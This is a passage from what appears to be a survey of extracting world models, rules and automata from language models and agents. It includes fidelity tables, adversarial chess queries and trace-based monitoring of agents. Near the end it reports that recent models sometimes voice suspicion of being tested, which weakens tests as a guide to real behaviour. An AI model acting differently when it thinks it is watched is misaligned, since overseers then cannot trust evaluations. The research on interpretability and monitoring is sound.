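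The models trained on shortest routes may have scored low partly because of their training. They should give a low probability to a legal turn that is seldom on a shortest route, and the tests then treat that turn as forbidden. But these models also handled detours poorly. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Training routes had about 40 turns on average, so only about a third of the routes would have contained a replacement, and most of those must have failed. With 10% of turns replaced, only 8% of routes were valid. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced.

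*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi test with narrow 48-layer transformers and found that the extra depth substantially improved results. It also changed the test routes so that they required no planning further ahead than the training routes, because planning failures can look like errors in the map.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models of the time on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21% on compression. The best compression score was 53%, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. (The text of the paper says that no model exceeded 40%, but its table gives 53%.)

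### Rules and trees from language models

More recent work has extracted rules from language models trained for a single classification task. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model separately for each of six yes-or-no tasks. The extracted rules add up weighted evidence from 16 variables, each named after a word. A variable is on if the model's internal values, translated into its vocabulary, point strongly to that word at some position in the text.

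For comparison, they fitted the same kind of rule to the classifier's answers using only words that actually appear in the text. This is close to a pedagogical method. Fidelity on new texts was as follows:

| Task | Always the most common answer | 16 words in the text | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
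| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

Adding more words to the rules did not close the gap. On the five tasks with enough words to test, rules with 32 words averaged 74.6%, compared with 91.6% for 16 internal variables. But the classifier's answers do contain enough information for high fidelity. A small neural network trained on those answers, with only the text as input, matched the classifier on 92.8% of texts across all six tasks, though the network itself is not readable.

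The internal variables are less readable than their names make them seem. The word that names a variable appears in the text in only about 10% of the cases in which the variable is on. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, "soooo" turns on the variable "amazing", so a reader cannot tell from the text whether the variable is on.

On 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the rules with internal variables repeated 66.2% of the errors, and the word rules repeated 50.9%. Gao and colleagues then refitted the rules' weights to the correct answers, keeping the same internal variables. Fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the rules still repeated 63.7% of the errors. Most of what the rules captured about the classifiers therefore came from the variables, which outsiders cannot observe, rather than from how the rules combine them.

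Other projects get rules from language models without trying to describe the models themselves. In *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), a language model generates rules about a subject, and a statistical procedure arranges them into a decision tree for classifying data. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) is closer to rule extraction, because its tree imitates the decisions of a language model that supervises another system. The method splits a rule when the model's decisions contradict it, and sends cases that no trusted rule covers back to the model.

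*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) extracts automata from recorded runs of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Its automata for twelve datasets have 7 to 43 states. Each state stands for the type of the most recent action, such as "search" or "edit", so the automaton ignores earlier actions.

These automata could replay almost every step of new runs, but this score measures whether the automaton allowed each action, not whether it predicted it, so it is not a measure of fidelity. On one set of customer-service tasks, a single automaton perfectly replayed the runs of four language models. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the automaton's structure more than the model does. We can therefore learn little from such an automaton about what distinguishes one model from another, but it is still useful for monitoring, and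 features based on such automata helped predict which runs would fail. *ATLAS* (2026) first uses a language model to group an agent's actions and observations into broader categories, then learns an automaton from the result. Its main example is an agent that tests computer systems for security weaknesses.

All of this work covers narrow tasks, and none of it produces a tree, rule list or automaton that describes how a general-purpose language model responds to open-ended text.

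### Choosing text queries

TREPAN draws each feature of a query separately, but words drawn that way rarely form a sentence. A guide like the one Carrasco and colleagues use keeps queries meaningful, but it limits the study to the few sentences the guide allows.

Another option is to edit real texts. Gao and colleagues deleted the words linked to the variable that contributed most to a rule's answer. This moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction an average of 12 percentage points more often than deleting the same number of random words did. In one text, deleting "dark" and "shameless" changed the classifier's answer from toxic to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. Gao and colleagues used internal values to choose the words, but an outsider could try deletions one at a time.

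Queries can also aim directly at a model's mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and played against them, making only legal moves, until the model made an illegal one or the game ended. How often a model failed depended heavily on how they chose their moves:

| Opponent's moves | Games with an illegal move: model trained on 10 million random games |
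|---|---|
| The model's own preferred legal moves | 17% |
| The legal moves the model considers least likely | 52% |
| Random legal moves | 67% |
| Moves that make an illegal reply most likely | 97% |

Random moves sometimes reveal fewer of a chess model's errors than the model's own preferred moves do. With a model trained on 16 million human games, random moves led to an illegal move in 11% of games, compared with 29% for the model's preferred moves. The most effective strategy requires the model's probabilities and a complete set of rules for what counts as a mistake. Chess has such rules, but ordinary text doesn't.

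Even simple queries may be impractical for agents. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) points out that nobody can run an agent thousands of times on a live system to answer L*'s queries, and describes a method that learns from two to ten recorded runs instead. Records of real use are also valuable because recent models sometimes output text expressing suspicion that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a weaker guide to their behaviour in use. But records cover only situations that arose, so they cannot replace queries about rare ones.
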